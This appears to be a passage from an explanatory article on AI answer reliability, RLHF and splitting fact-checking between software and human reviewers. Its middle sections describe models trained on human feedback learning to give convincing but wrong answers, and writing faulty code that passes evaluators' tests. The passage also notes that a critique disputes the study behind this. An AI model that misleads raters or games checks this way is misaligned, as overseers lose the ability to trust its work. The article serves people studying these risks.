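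This shows that the proposed scoring would reward more careful models, though developers may not adopt it. Users can try something similar by writing "answer only if you are at least 90% sure", since the models declined more often when the stated penalty was higher. But they were still overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the agreement check, so they would have done better by never answering.

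### How training can hide errors

Human ratings can also teach a model to make errors that people do not notice, because raters penalise only the errors they see. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they rate highly.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and raters notice 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 50% overall. If training then removes the errors they noticed, 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain. The model now makes half as many errors, but raters would notice only 18% of those left. This can happen without any intent to deceive on the model's part.

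In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge a model's answers under time pressure, before and after the model was trained on human feedback. The training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming tasks. On the programming tasks, the model learned to write faulty code that was harder to read but passed all the evaluators' tests.

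These numbers now look doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported major bugs in the experiments that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. They corrected and repeated one experiment and found no support for the original result. They did not repeat the others, and they do not dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading answers. That concern remains reasonable, but there is no reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

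The programming experiment is also relevant to automatic checks. According to the full version of the critique, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, not for getting good human ratings. A model trained to pass a particular check may learn to satisfy it without doing the task properly. Developers who use a citation checker in training should therefore measure the results with a different checker.

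### Dividing the work

Software can reasonably check every link, look up every reference, compare every quotation with its source, and make a first judgment on whether each claim has support. Suppose a report has 200 claims, 20 of them unsupported, and the checker performs like DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5. It would flag about 16 of the unsupported claims and 14 of the supported ones. At ten minutes per claim, a person could review the 30 flagged claims in five hours, compared with about 33 hours for all 200.

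The person should see the checker's evidence as well as its verdict. If there isn't time to review every disputed claim, reviewing some still helps. Huang and colleagues calculated that the experts' accuracy would have reached 85.3% instead of 90.9% if they had reviewed a random half of the disagreements in each round.

Even if the software flags nothing, a person should check sources it could not open, conclusions drawn from several sources, and claims where an error could do serious harm. A person also has to look for missing facts, which a claim-by-claim checker cannot flag.

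About 4 of the 170 claims that the software passed would still be unsupported. An organisation can measure such misses by having people check a random sample of passed claims without seeing the software's verdict. A single report contains too few misses for a useful estimate, but thorough checkers should find about nine in 400 passed claims from many reports. Testing the software on planted errors is quicker but may overstate its accuracy. Rao and colleagues report that the reference checker in *CiteAudit* was 97% accurate on generated test cases but only 90% accurate on real ones.
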